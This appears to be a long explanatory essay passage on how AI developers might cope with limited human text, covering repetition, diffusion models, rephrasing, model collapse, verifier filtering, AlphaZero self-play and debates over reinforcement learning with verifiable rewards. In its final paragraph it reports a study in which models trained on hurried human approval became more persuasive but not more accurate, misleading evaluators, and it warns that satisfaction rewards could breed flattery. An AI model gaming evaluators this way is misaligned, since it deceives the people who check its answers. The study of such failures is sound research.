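In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go if computation were free and human text were limited to 200 million tokens. When they tuned the usual methods, including repetition, as well as they could, the loss fell no lower than 3.75, and making the model larger eventually raised it. They then found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With that change, every increase in size lowered the loss, and they estimated that it would approach 3.43.

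Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better still, because each model learns somewhat different features of the text. Kim and colleagues estimated that averaging unlimited models of unlimited size would give a loss of 3.17, which the usual methods would need 5.17 times as much text to match. The best group they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual methods would with 3.75 times as much text. Running many models takes a lot of computation, but they trained a single small model on the output of eight others and kept 83 per cent of the benefit.

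The same approach also helped a model that had already been trained, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Eight copies trained this way on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and averaged together scored 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for one copy trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion tokens. However, about half of the improvement over ordinary training on the 4 billion tokens came from smaller training batches and repetition, and the starting model had already been trained on an enormous amount of other text.

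Diffusion language models seemed to offer a much larger gain. A diffusion model learns to predict randomly hidden tokens from the words on both sides, while an ordinary model learns to predict the next token. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same passage gives the model a slightly different task each time. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of each kind on between 25 and 100 million distinct tokens. With 100 million tokens, ordinary models did best after 50 passes and diffusion models after 500. Using Muennighoff's formula, the researchers estimated R* for diffusion at about 500, which would raise the ceiling from 16 to about 500 times the distinct text.

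*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage at a larger scale. After roughly 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code, a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook an ordinary model trained under matched conditions. Adding noise to the ordinary model's training helped but did not close the gap.

Later experiments suggest that much of this advantage came from poorly chosen training settings for the ordinary models. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared models with 257 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the ordinary model had a loss of 3.88 and the diffusion model 3.60. Much stronger weight decay lowered these losses to 3.42 and 3.48. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the small gap does not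 show that the ordinary model was better. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also traces most of the benefit to randomly removing tokens and reports that ordinary models can match it with suitable settings.

Xu and colleagues then trained ordinary models on both intact passages and copies with some tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much human text. The benefit was about five times as large at 1.4 billion parameters as at 72 million, which is encouraging for larger models. But the comparison with diffusion shows that developers can't multiply the published gains together. Several of these methods prevent the same overfitting, so once a model uses one of them, the others have less to improve.

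### How much language a child hears

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears at most about 100 million words by age 13. DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion training tokens are roughly 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times as many. If a person can learn a language from so few words, current training methods must be failing to use much of the information in their data.

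The experiments above used amounts of text closer to the amount of language a child receives. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model on about 750 million words, repeated many times. It scored a little over 56 per cent on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a description of an everyday scene. Guessing would score 25 per cent, and people score about 95 per cent.

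The comparison is unfair to the model in some ways. A child sees what people are talking about, can try things and ask questions, and has a brain shaped by evolution. Language models also cover many more subjects than any 13-year-old. The child's example therefore shows that a learner can learn from far fewer words, but not that the words alone would be enough.

### Rewriting web pages

A rewritten page can state the same facts in another order, explain a step the writer skipped, or put a rambling forum discussion in the style of an encyclopaedia. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues had an existing model rewrite pages from C4 and reported that adding the new versions to the originals made training about three times as fast.

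Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested how much repeated rewriting could help with 200 million tokens from about 164,000 web documents. They had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite each document as an encyclopaedia article up to 32 times, then trained 300-million-parameter models on the originals and the rewrites together. The loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much human text. Most of the gain came well before the 32nd version, and the researchers expected little from further ones.

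They did better by joining all the versions of a document into one long text, with the original at the end. This raised the gain to 1.64 times. They suspect that the order matters for the reason Finzi and colleagues gave for their chess result: a rewritten version usually leaves out some detail, so predicting the original from it is harder than the reverse and teaches the model more. In another method, the Llama model wrote passages of reasoning that led from one part of a document to the next, which was worth 1.80 times as much human text.

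| Method | Equivalent increase in human text | Human text used | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much stronger weight decay | 2.1 times | 200 million tokens | 1.4 billion parameters |
| The same, averaged over five models | 3.75 times | 200 million tokens | Five of 1.4 billion |
| Hidden tokens, added to strong weight decay | About 1.3 times | 200 to 400 million tokens | 1.4 billion |
| Rewritten documents | 1.48 times | 200 million tokens | 300 million |
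| Rewritten versions joined together | 1.64 times | 200 million tokens | 300 million |
| Reasoning inserted into documents | 1.80 times | 200 million tokens | 300 million |

Each gain in the table is relative to its own baseline. For example, the baseline for the last three rows already had well-tuned weight decay.

Larger studies have mostly measured how much less training a model needs, not how much less human text it needs. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. With a large data budget, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on textbook-style text generated from scratch did notably worse on many kinds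 of text, especially with small data budgets.

DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, reported in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that its rewritten web text allowed training up to 7.7 times as fast as ordinary open web data. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on it outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens from Cosmopedia, an older synthetic collection. DatologyAI has an obvious interest in the result, but Kang's group and Kim's also found, independently, that a mixture works well.

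Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, compared rewriting with repetition on a much larger model in its 2025 report on Kimi K2. Ten passes over the original text gave a score of 23.8 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while one pass over ten rewritten versions gave 28.9 per cent. It is unclear whether the extra five points came from the original text or from the model that rewrote it.

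### Clearer presentation or borrowed knowledge

A rewriting model can help by making a page easier to learn from or by adding knowledge from other pages. Suppose someone writes on a web page that they "left the blue crystals on the radiator and they went white". The rewriter might state clearly that the blue crystals lost their colour when heated. It might also add that they were copper sulfate and had lost water, which was not on the page. In the experiment, any gain from that addition counts as better use of the 200 million tokens, although the knowledge came from outside them.

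This is a serious problem for the results from Kim and colleagues, because their rewriter had learned from Meta's 15 trillion tokens, about 75,000 times as much text as the experiment was supposed to allow. They acknowledge the problem, but they could not train a rewriter from scratch on the same 200 million tokens because a model trained on so little text cannot reliably follow instructions.

They give several reasons to think that borrowed knowledge is not the whole explanation. When they trained a model five times as large, the rewritten text helped it more, although it had less to gain from a stronger model. Other studies found that larger rewriters stop helping beyond a certain size, and Kang's group saw no consistent advantage above about 8 billion parameters. If the benefit came mainly from the rewriter's knowledge, larger rewriters should keep producing better text because they know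 more. Suhas Kotha and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could improve on a test of facts by training on its own rephrased versions of the relevant documents.

The earlier experiments of Kim and colleagues include a cleaner control, in which no outside knowledge entered. They had a model with 300 million parameters generate text, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model did clearly better than the first, probably because learning from both the data and another model's output has an effect similar to averaging two models. In the 2026 experiments, averaging many models trained this way gave an estimated lowest loss of 3.32, almost the same as the 3.31 for ordinary models. Rephrasing lowered that limit by at least 0.12, so it must add something more, but the experiment does not show whether this was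 better presentation or Llama's knowledge.

The distinction matters if human-made data runs out, because the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use. Its gains would have to come from presentation, averaging, or combining facts scattered across the existing data. Combining facts could be valuable, since the model rewriting one page could draw on millions of others, but it could not supply facts that nobody recorded.

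### How model collapse happens

A simple example shows how model collapse can remove variety from one generation to the next. In a population with an average height of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, about two thirds of people are between 160 and 180 cm tall. A program measures 20 of these people, calculates the average and standard deviation of their heights, and generates 20 new heights from a normal distribution with those values. It then discards the original heights, fits a new distribution to the generated ones, and repeats the process.

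With only 20 people, the sample usually misses the very tall and the very short. The program also measures the spread around the sample's own average, which lies closer to the sample than the true average does. With n people in each sample, the expected variance (the square of the standard deviation) after t generations is

original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

so with 20 people it shrinks by 5 per cent each time. The table gives the standard deviation that corresponds to this variance, and the share of people over 190 cm if the average had stayed at 170.

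| Generation | Spread if new data replace old | Share over 190 cm | Spread if the program keeps all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0 cm | 2.3% | 10.0 cm |
| 10 | 7.7 cm | 0.5% | 9.6 cm |
| 20 | 6.0 cm | 0.04% | 9.6 cm |
| 50 | 2.8 cm | Almost none | 9.6 cm |
| 100 | 0.8 cm | Almost none | 9.6 cm |

The average drifts too, because each sample's average differs a little from the last. Eventually everyone in the invented population has nearly the same height, and that height is as unpredictable as the height of one person picked at random from the original crowd. Larger samples slow the process. With 1,000 people per generation, the spread would still be about 9.8 cm after 50 generations.

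Language has many rare items, such as unusual words, minority opinions and obscure facts, which are comparable to very tall and very short people. Satharasi and Iyengar describe the same mechanism in training data, where synthetic samples contain too many common features and too few rare ones. If one generation of a model fails to reproduce a fact, that fact is missing from the text used to train the next generation.

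Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this with language models in a 2024 article in *Nature*. They trained a small model from Meta, with 125 million parameters, on text from Wikipedia and had it generate a new dataset of the same size. They then trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in every generation, the decline was much smaller.

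### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues questioned the assumption that new data replace the old, since text on the web accumulates and developers can keep their archives. They trained small language models on children's stories, and other models to generate molecules and pictures of faces. Errors grew when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed roughly level when the researchers added it to all the earlier data.

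The height example shows why. If the program keeps all the earlier people, real and invented, the twentieth batch is only a twentieth of the data. At generation k, the expected variance falls by a fraction 1/(n × k²) instead of 1/n. These losses shrink so quickly that their sum is finite even over endless generations, because

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64

With 20 people per batch, the spread therefore never falls below about 9.6 cm. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to data. The error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces the old, but never exceeds 1.64 times the first model's error if new data is added to the old.

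With accumulation, the program is fitting ten times as much data by the tenth generation. Kim and colleagues criticise the comparison because the two procedures use different amounts of data and computation. A bound on the error also guarantees only that later models do not get much worse. In the height example, the estimate never gets better than the one from the first 20 real people, however many invented people are added.

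In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result. They showed mathematically that, in a regression problem, enlarging a dataset can eventually stop bringing any improvement even if only 1 per cent of it is synthetic. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser's bound, which concerns errors that build up over generations, whereas Dohmatob's result concerns a single training set with a fixed share of flawed data. Unlike random errors, errors shared across the synthetic data do not cancel out as the dataset grows. Kang's group found some support for each view. They saw no sign of decline from rephrased text, but mixtures with textbook-style material showed patterns consistent with collapse.

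### Filtering with a verifier

A developer can also check synthetic text before training on it. Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of a set of problems, and a verifier accepts 95 per cent of its correct answers and 10 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, the verifier accepts 38 correct ones and 6 wrong ones, so about 86 per cent of the accepted answers are correct. The next model can therefore train on better data than the first model could produce on its own.

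The same verifier is of little use when the model is nearly always wrong. If only 1 per cent of answers are correct, about 91 per cent of the accepted ones are still wrong, because there are so many wrong answers that even the small share the verifier accepts outnumbers the correct ones. Filtering can also reduce variety. If easy problems are far more likely to produce an accepted answer, they will make up a growing share of the data unless the developer corrects for this.

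In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues tested verification on models that calculate properties of matrices and models that summarise news. Both kinds deteriorated when trained on unselected synthetic data. Using a verifier to select the better outputs prevented this, even when the verifier was imperfect. The verifier must, however, distinguish good answers from bad ones in a way that the generating model does not already. A proof checker or a set of software tests can do that, but a model grading its own essays may approve its own mistakes, as Musk conceded.

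### Which conditions resemble practice

Developers keep old copies of the web, mix synthetic text with human text, as Arcee did, and filter what they collect, as DeepSeek does. People also filter some text without meaning to, because they are more likely to publish a chatbot's answer if they find it useful, and they often edit it first. Current practice is therefore much closer to accumulation with imperfect filtering than to the complete replacement that produced the jackrabbits.

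It fits some subjects less well. Old archives are no help with a programming language released in 2026, and much of the early writing about it may come from models trained on little text about it. Human languages with few writers have a similar problem, because machine-translated pages could outnumber the originals. An average loss might not reveal collapse in these areas, since they make up a small part of the data.

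The experiments also follow a single line of models, each trained on the previous one's text, while developers use text from many different models. Using many sources could preserve variety if the models make different mistakes, but it would help much less if most of them had learned from the same few predecessors.

### From small models to the largest

Nearly all the data-efficiency experiments used between 25 million and 10 billion distinct tokens. Kim and colleagues fitted curves to their results from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the advantage of their methods should stay about the same as the amount of data grows. But they tested only four amounts of data, and DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens are about 20,000 times the largest. The largest comparison in the repetition study by Muennighoff and colleagues used 178 billion tokens, still less than 1 per cent of DeepSeek-V4's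 total.

The assumption of unlimited computation is just as far from current practice. Kim's smaller models had 1.5 parameters for every token of human text and were trained on that text 16 times. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens with the same ratio and number of passes would have about 50 trillion parameters and take roughly 1.6 × 10²⁹ operations, three times the computation Epoch AI expected for the largest training run in 2028. Each model in the best group of five had nearly five times as many parameters per token, and scaling up that group would take at least 30 times Epoch AI's figure. Developers could get the full gains only once computation is much cheaper, but they could use milder versions of these methods well before then.

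Most of the gains also multiply the value of the stock by a fixed factor. If demand grew at its historical rate, it would offset a 5.17-fold gain in less than two years and a 1.80-fold gain in about eight months, though disclosed training sets have grown more slowly since April 2025.

These studies mainly measure loss on web text, backed up by simple tests that suit small models. They don't show whether the same methods would help a leading model prove theorems or repair software. The companies that could find out have published little about how often they repeat or rewrite their data. If they already do both, their current models include part of the improvement that these experiments suggest is possible.

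## Experiments on learning from trial and reward

A model that learns from rewards for its actions (reinforcement learning) might get structure from those actions instead of from human records. That would undercut the premise that no other source can supply structure fast enough. Go is a good test because researchers at Google DeepMind built strong Go programs both with and without training on human games.

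### Go with and without human games

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which began by imitating people. The researchers trained a neural network on 30 million positions from an internet Go server until it could predict an expert's next move 57 per cent of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. A win earned a reward of +1 and a loss −1, and training made moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less so. After this training, the copy beat the original network in more than 80 per cent of their games.

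Even at this stage, there were too few human games to train one part of AlphaGo, the network that estimated who would win from a given position. When the researchers trained it on the human games, it memorised their outcomes, and its error on new positions (0.37) was about twice its error on positions it had trained on (0.19). They then had the program play against itself and collected 30 million positions, each from a different game. After training on these, the network had an error of 0.234 on new positions, almost the same as on the ones it had trained on.

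AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules and saw no human games. It beat an earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to none, according to a summary of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017).

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used a single network that gives two outputs for any position: a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result. Both are worthless at first because the network's parameters are random. Before each move, the program searches ahead, using p to decide which lines to explore and v to judge where they lead. The search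 spends more time on moves that turn out well, and the share of time it spends on each move becomes an improved set of probabilities, π. The program chooses a move according to π and continues to the end of the game, where the rules determine the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π × log p + c × (sum of the squared parameters)

The squared difference trains the network to forecast the actual result. The term with π trains the network's move probabilities to match those from the search, and the last term keeps the parameters small. A better network makes the next search better, so the cycle can repeat.

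Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the games and another 64 to train the network. Training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions counting repeats. That is nearly 100 times the number of positions from human games that AlphaGo had started from. After eight hours AlphaZero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It later won 60 of 100 games against a copy of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, though the best AlphaGo Zero had trained for far longer.

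AlphaZero discovered all 12 of the most common human chess openings for itself and played each of them frequently. People and the program arrived at these openings from the same rules, so the openings are more than human conventions. This helps to show that much of the structure recorded in centuries of chess writing came from the game itself.

### Why Go suited self-play

Go has exact rules, so a computer can work out the consequences of any move without error. The rules also determine who won each finished game, so nobody has to judge the quality of play. The program can play itself as many times as its owners can afford, and its opponent is always about as strong as it is. As explained earlier, the rules imply which groups of stones are safe. Self-play supplied the computation needed to find out which ones are, without any evidence from outside the board.

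The search was also important. The result of a game carries at most one bit of information, or slightly more if draws are possible, and a game can last hundreds of moves. AlphaZero searched at every move, which gave its network a detailed target for each position instead of just the result of the whole game.

People still provided the rules, the design of the network and the learning method, though some of that contribution may shrink. In a November 2025 talk, *The Era of Experience*, Silver presented DiscoRL, a system that he said had discovered better reinforcement learning algorithms than any people had designed. But AlphaZero also supports Casado's doubts about generality. Although the same method worked for Go and chess, the researchers had to train a separate copy for each game, because what the program had learned about Go did not carry over to chess.

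### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept much of the exhaustion argument. They think developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that progress from such data alone is already slowing. They reject its conclusion because a system that acts can produce its own data, which improves as the system does.

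Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that treats formal mathematics somewhat like a game. It needed about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians to start, then generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

For subjects without a proof checker, Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which measure an action's effects. For example, if an expert scores a system's cake recipes on paper, the system can never learn to make a good cake that the expert underrates. It could learn to make one if people ate the cakes and reported how they tasted. Silver and Sutton also argue that a system trained on the texts of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the texts of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking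 by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton expect that AI systems will have to do the same.

This is close to Casado's view that text contains human abstractions and not the world itself, but Silver and Sutton propose a solution. Their proposal also avoids the limit set by the data processing inequality, because an experiment produces evidence that was not in the records.

Learning this way from physical experiments can take too much time and money. A laboratory that ran one experiment a minute would need about 5,500 years to run as many as AlphaZero had training positions. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, raised this objection on a panel with Silver in September 2025. He expects the method to work well where experiments are fast and nearly free, as Harris (2025) reports in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*. Another panellist,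 Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, said that a system learning by trial and error to control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider could melt the beam pipe with one mistake. Silver agreed that the method belongs where a system can learn from small mistakes. He and Sutton also concede that the earlier game-playing programs never moved from simulations to open-ended problems.

### Sutton's objection to synthetic data

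Sutton went further in August 2026. On *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he called the use of synthetic data to get past the limits of the internet "just a big mistake". He argued that the world is vastly more complicated than any program that simulates it, so training data from such a program covers only a tiny part of what a system will encounter. For example, an assistant cannot learn from a simulation what the person in front of it is thinking.

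Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, added that people have to decide which synthetic data is good. For a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does, he said experts would have to work out much of the solution before anyone could generate suitable training data. Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, replied that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and then adjust the system on real roads, apparently with success. Javed answered that this takes large teams of engineers who keep correcting the simulator. He would prefer systems to build simulators from their own experience and correct them as they go.

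These arguments show that a simulation is incomplete, but it can still be useful. AlphaZero's games were also computer-generated, and they worked because the program could reproduce Go exactly. The Next Web, a technology news site, similarly says in its report on the podcast that Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Sutton and Javed also have a commercial interest in the alternative, since Oak Lab is trying to build systems that never stop learning from experience.

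### The case for starting with human text

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, thinks that learning from experience alone fails because the agent starts without useful knowledge. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Patel, he described working on Universe, an OpenAI project in which an agent tried to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that clicks at random almost never completes a task, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. If a task took ten correct clicks and each random click had a 1 per cent chance of being right, the agent would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. He said developers now train such agents successfully because they start with a language model that already contains information about what web pages are for.

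Karpathy calls pretraining a "crappy evolution". A zebra can run within minutes of its birth because it inherits most of that ability, and he thinks human text gives a model a comparable head start. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that evolution mostly provides a way of learning. The human genome, at about three gigabytes, is much too small to specify every connection in a brain. Karpathy answered that pretraining provides both knowledge and general methods of solving problems. He suspects the knowledge may even hold models back by making them rely on memory when they face something unfamiliar, and he would like to remove some of it.

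AlphaZero avoided Universe's problem because one player usually wins a game of Go even when both play at random. Self-play therefore provides a useful reward from the beginning. In most computer tasks, random actions rarely earn a reward, so for them Karpathy is probably right that human text, or something equally informative, has to come first.

But if human text is only a starting point, its role is much smaller than the exhaustion argument requires, because every new model can start from the same text. Sutton doesn't object in principle to prior knowledge either. He told Sequoia Capital that it should work together with learning, and that his complaint is about models that stop learning once people start using them.

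### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model made the combination of human text and trial and reward widely known. The company took a model that had completed pretraining and trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The procedure repeats a few steps:

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests.
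2. It writes a group of attempts, for example 16, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
3. A verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A small additional reward encourages the required format.
4. The program compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

   advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

5. Training makes every token in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and every token in the others less probable, with a limit on how far the model can move in one step.

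If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success changes the model more. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem with this method, although some other algorithms would still make the failed attempts less likely.

During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students, rose from about 16 to over 70 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to go back over its own steps. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the final R1 model on several thousand readable examples before reinforcement learning.

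The verifier gives much less information per attempt than ordinary text does. If half of the attempts succeed, each verdict carries one bit, and if one in a thousand succeeds, the average verdict carries about 0.01 bits. One attempt can run to more than 100,000 tokens, as in the training of Xiaomi's MiMo model. Usually nothing like AlphaZero's search shows which steps were good, so training also rewards any mistakes in the reasoning behind a correct answer. This makes it plausible that reinforcement learning mainly adjusts abilities a model already has.

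### Whether the ability was already there

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested that possibility with a measure called pass@k. A model gets k attempts at a problem and passes if at least one is correct. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and researchers average the result over all the problems in a test. Suppose there are two problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solves one of them in 20 per cent of attempts and the other in 2 per cent. Afterwards it solves the easier one 90 per cent of the time and the harder one never.

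| Attempts per problem (k) | Average before training | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has made this model four times as good on its first attempt, but it can now solve only half as many problems.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on problems in mathematics, programming and interpreting images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the models before reinforcement learning) overtook them as the number of attempts grew to the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved with one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share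 solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a test of school mathematics, the base model gave at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems. It is also hard to explain the programming results by guessing, because a program has to pass all its tests.

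They concluded that reinforcement learning does not give a model fundamentally new ways of reasoning. Part of their evidence is that the base model already assigned a high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did let the model solve more problems at every k they tested. But the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been trained by reinforcement learning, so the question of whether that training produced new ways of reasoning applies to it too.

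A wide range of possible answers had also helped AlphaGo. In its search, the network trained to imitate people was a better source of candidate moves than the network improved through self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the best one.

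Pass@k has a weakness as a test of what a model can do. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would solve any problem, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. They chose values of k that are practical to run, so the boundary between old and new ability depends partly on researchers' computing budgets. AlphaGo's first network also gave some probability to every winning move, but few people would say that it could already play at champion level.

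### How the dispute stood in 2026

Several groups replied that Yue and colleagues had studied training that was too short or poorly directed. In ProRL, a 2025 project, Nvidia researchers trained a model for much longer and reported that it could then solve problems the base model could not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum.

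The most informative reply is *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which tracked individual problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some problems that the base model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others, which hid the gain in the average. When the researchers trained only on problems where none of eight attempts had succeeded, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of their tests. Training on problems that the model already solved more often could lower pass@256.

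*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains how a model might lose a solution. Suppose the model usually takes an approach that fails, but in 2 per cent of attempts takes one that works. In a group of 16 attempts, there is a 72 per cent chance that the working approach never appears. Training can then commit the model to the wrong approach before it has received a reward for the right one. The paper also proposes a method that preserves such rare solutions, but does not claim that the method finds new ones.

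Making existing skills more reliable may be enough to produce new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that a long solution requires every step to succeed. If a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate to 98 per cent per step, the model will solve the long one 36 per cent of the time, without having learned any new kind of step.

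Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, favour the view that training only brings out existing ability. They followed a model with about 1 billion parameters through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. Its accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, and the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They also trained simple classifiers to detect mistakes in reasoning from the model's internal activity, and these worked about equally well at every stage. But the experiment cannot settle the matter, because the model was small and the base model had failed on only 5.5 per cent of the problems, which left little room for new ability to show. The trained model also solved more problems than the base model at large k, whereas Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved fewer.

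These results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, but can extend them if the problems are hard enough and the training preserves variety. Nearly all of the evidence comes from small open models. Outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison on the strongest systems because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release their base models.

The distinction matters less to the exhaustion argument than it might appear. With each of the six algorithms Yue and colleagues tried, the trained model's success rate on one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's with 256 attempts. Even if pretraining set a fixed limit, developers could therefore make considerable progress before reaching it.

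### Models that set their own tasks

Training with a verifier still requires problems, and people wrote most of the ones that DeepSeek and others used. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model write its own. One copy of the model proposes small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output. Another copy tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answer. The proposer earns

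reward = 1 − the solver's success rate

unless the solver always fails, in which case it earns nothing. It also earns nothing for a puzzle that the solver always gets right, so it has a reason to look for puzzles that are difficult but possible.

A model with 7 billion parameters gained about 10 percentage points on average across tests of programming and mathematics, although it had practised only on code. The "zero" means that the model used no human-written tasks after pretraining. The underlying model had already learned from trillions of tokens, including much code written by people, so the experiment does not show that a model can do without human records.

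The method also depends on how reliably the computer checks the answers. *R-Zero* (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, has one model invent mathematics problems for another, without an outside checker. The solver answers each problem several times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. Scores rose over three rounds of training, but as the problems became harder, the share of these majority answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent. If that trend continued, the model would increasingly learn from its own mistakes, as in model collapse. In Go, by contrast, the rules determine the winner as reliably for experts as for beginners.

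### Beyond problems with checkable answers

Casado doubts that skills learned in fields where fixed rules narrow the search carry over to other fields. In *Absolute Zero*, practice on code improved a model's mathematics, which is some evidence against his view, though the two subjects are closely related and a computer can check answers in both.

In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of the gains in mathematics did not carry over to other kinds of task. When they trained the same model on mathematics alone by two different methods, reinforcement learning generally preserved or improved its performance on other tasks, while training it to imitate written solutions often damaged its general abilities.

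Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared six subjects, and their results partly support Casado. The model improved at mathematics, programming and science after reinforcement learning in other subjects. It improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when it practised on them directly. The researchers suggest that pretraining had covered the first group much more thoroughly. If so, reinforcement learning in one subject can improve others, but mainly those that human text has already covered well.

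Using human approval as the reward does not solve the problem. In a 2024 experiment, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to satisfy human evaluators who had limited time to check answers to reading and programming questions. The models became more convincing but not more accurate, and the evaluators accepted more wrong answers than before the training. Grounded rewards could help, because a program that crashes in use has failed no matter how persuasively it was described. But a reward based on users' reported satisfaction could still encourage flattery.

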